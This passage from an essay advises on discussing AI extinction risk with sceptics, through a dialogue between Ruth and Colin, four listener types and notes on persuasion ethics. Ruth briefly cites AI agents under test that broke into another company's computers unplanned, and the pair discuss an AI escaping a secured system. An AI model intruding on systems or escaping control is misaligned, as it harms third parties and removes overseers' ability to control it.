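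Ruth laughs and says her first boss spent 1999 fixing dates in a payroll system. Afterwards people told him he'd wasted a year, and he never found out whether they were right. She and the sceptic are now exchanging stories without judging each other, which is the part of deep canvassing that made it effective in the immigration experiment. Neither story proves anything about AI, and Ruth doesn't claim that hers does.

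Then she concedes the points she thinks are fair. "You're right about the number. It's a guess, and I don't like it when people quote it as if it weren't. I don't think the companies should get much credit for warning us, either." Yeomans and colleagues' work supports acknowledging his view, and research on two-sided messages supports admitting objections as long as she also answers them. She shouldn't concede anything she doesn't believe, because Colin may repeat it back to her next month.

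She answers, "I still think there's a real chance that it kills us all. My guess is about 5%, and people who know much more than I do say anything from almost nothing to almost certain." She speaks in the first person, which leaves Colin free to disagree. She also puts her uncertainty in numbers, which reduced trust less than vague doubt did in the experiments on unemployment figures.

Colin asks why she believes it, so she gives him one reason he can check. "In July, OpenAI was testing some AI agents, and they broke into another company's computers. Nobody had planned that. The security was bad, so it doesn't prove that a future system would kill anyone, but it made me less sure that the companies can control what they're building. Have a look and tell me what you think." One reason is enough for a five-minute conversation, and if she gave several, he could attack the weakest and ignore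 the rest. She mentions the bad security because he would find out about it as soon as he looked.

"So somebody left the door open," says Colin. "That's not an uprising."

"No, it isn't. What would you have to see before it bothered you?"

He thinks about it. "One getting out when they'd locked the door properly."

"That would bother me more as well," says Ruth. "And if they build much stronger ones for a few years and nothing like that happens, I'll worry less." This exchange is a small version of the search for cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. It commits both of them to taking certain evidence seriously, and Ruth's willingness to worry less shows that she could change her mind too.

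She ends with, "Anyway, I'll leave it with you. Do you want another drink?" A mother whom Gagneur counselled remembered him ending similarly. He told her that he worried about unvaccinated children, then said he would respect whatever she decided, and she called that sentence "worth all the gold in the world". This is only one grateful mother's account, but it shows that a speaker can state a strong opinion openly without demanding agreement.

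Colin still thinks extinction is unlikely. The average effects in the canvassing trials were so small that many good conversations probably end about here. But he has said what would worry him, and he may bring the subject up himself next time.

### Four kinds of listener

Colin was irritated by how people talk about the risk. Other people dismiss it for different reasons, and Ruth's approach would work badly with some of them. Gagneur and Auger place parents on a scale from refusing all vaccines to accepting all of them, and adapt the conversation to each parent's position. The advice below applies the same idea to AI, as an untested rule of thumb.

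**An uninterested listener** says "maybe" and changes the subject. She may think the danger is real, like the quarter of American voters who expected extinction but didn't name AI as a top issue. She may also have more urgent things to think about, such as a sick parent. A longer speech about how bad extinction would be is unlikely to help. The speaker could ask what she has noticed about AI in her own work, and mention the larger worry in a sentence if it fits. If she becomes curious, a single request, such as an email before a particular vote, is easier to accept than a new cause.

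**A listener irritated by the manner** complains about tone, hype, money or repetition. The speaker should ask what bothers him and concede any fair complaints. If the speaker caused the irritation, the quickest remedy is to apologise, for example by saying, "I went on about this at your birthday, and I'm sorry." If the listener distrusts people who worry about AI in general, someone from his own side may do better. Once the irritation has gone, he may still disagree and have good objections.

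**An informed and unconvinced listener** knows the arguments and can say why she rejects them. If she is a machine learning engineer, she may feel patronised when asked about a time somebody showed her compassion. She is more likely to enjoy being asked where she thinks the argument fails, what probability she would give and what would change it. The speaker has more to learn from her than from other listeners, but shouldn't expect to change her mind, since the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project barely changed their views after 80 hours of reading and debate. It may be more productive to ask whether she would support outside safety tests given her own estimate of the risk.

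**A hostile listener** insults the speaker or wants a fight. The most hesitant mothers in the French trial changed most, but that result may not apply to hostile listeners, who haven't agreed to a discussion. All the mothers in the trial had agreed to take part, and 257 eligible mothers had refused, including 53 who said they weren't interested in vaccination. Gagneur and Auger aim only for an open discussion with parents who refuse all vaccines, and leave planning the injections for parents who are closer to accepting them. With a hostile listener, a conversation that ends without a row is a decent result. Online, one calm reply may be worth writing for other readers, and the Wikipedia finding suggests that receptive wording will attract fewer insults. A second or third reply mostly gives the hostile person another chance to show off.

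The same person can move between these groups in one evening, so it is safer to ask what someone thinks than to guess. Accusing an informed sceptic of denial can quickly make them hostile, and an angry sceptic may calm down after a fair concession.

### When to stop

The clearest sign that a listener has had enough is that they ask to stop, or decline to talk in the first place. Many people are too polite to say so, and instead give shorter answers, look around the room, make a joke to change the subject or agree with everything in a flat voice. A speaker who is unsure can ask, "Have you had enough of this?" and should believe the answer.

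The conversation should also end when both people start repeating themselves. If the listener can describe the speaker's view accurately and still disagrees, the speaker has explained it successfully and has no more to do for now. Continuing would pressure the listener and add to the message fatigue that leaves people annoyed by the next headline.

Ruth should also stop if she notices that she wants to win, is listening only for a gap to speak in, or has begun to say things she isn't sure of. Worry about a shared danger makes these habits more likely, but one friend's opinion rarely decides anything, and the friendship matters for its own sake.

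After stopping, Ruth can return to the subject when Colin raises it or when something new happens, such as the escape from a properly secured system that he said would bother him. Participants in the trials had just one conversation, which lasted roughly 5 to 30 minutes. If she brings the subject up every Friday, he will probably stop coming.

### Persuasion and respect

Verger's midwives were to respect each mother's autonomy and also steer the conversation towards vaccination, two aims that can conflict. Public health services can defend the steering because the evidence for childhood vaccines is very strong and an unvaccinated baby can catch measles. The case for AI risk is much less settled. Well-informed people put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from about one in a thousand to near certainty, so a speaker can't claim to be guiding a friend towards the known right answer.

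Stories can help persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Kalla and Broockman explain that people find a story harder to argue with than a stated reason, and become less critical when a story absorbs them. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense could tell Ruth a story too, perhaps about a cousin who was so frightened of AI that he dropped out of university. If she would call that manipulation, she should be careful with her own stories. She can tell Colin about her old boss to explain how she thinks about warnings, but she shouldn't pick the saddest story she knows to stop him from thinking.

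It helps to ask whether a method would still work if you explained it to the listener. Ruth could tell Colin, "I'm trying to ask you more questions, because I know I lecture people about this," and he would probably be pleased. But she could not comfortably tell him, "I'm agreeing with you about the companies so that you'll lower your guard."

Ruth should aim to help Colin reach a considered judgement, even if he concludes that she is wrong. She also has to be open to changing her own mind. If he correctly points out that she has never read a serious critic of the arguments she finds convincing, she should read one and tell him what she made of it, even if her estimate falls from 5% to 1%. If nothing he could say would change her estimate, she shouldn't tell him that she may be wrong.
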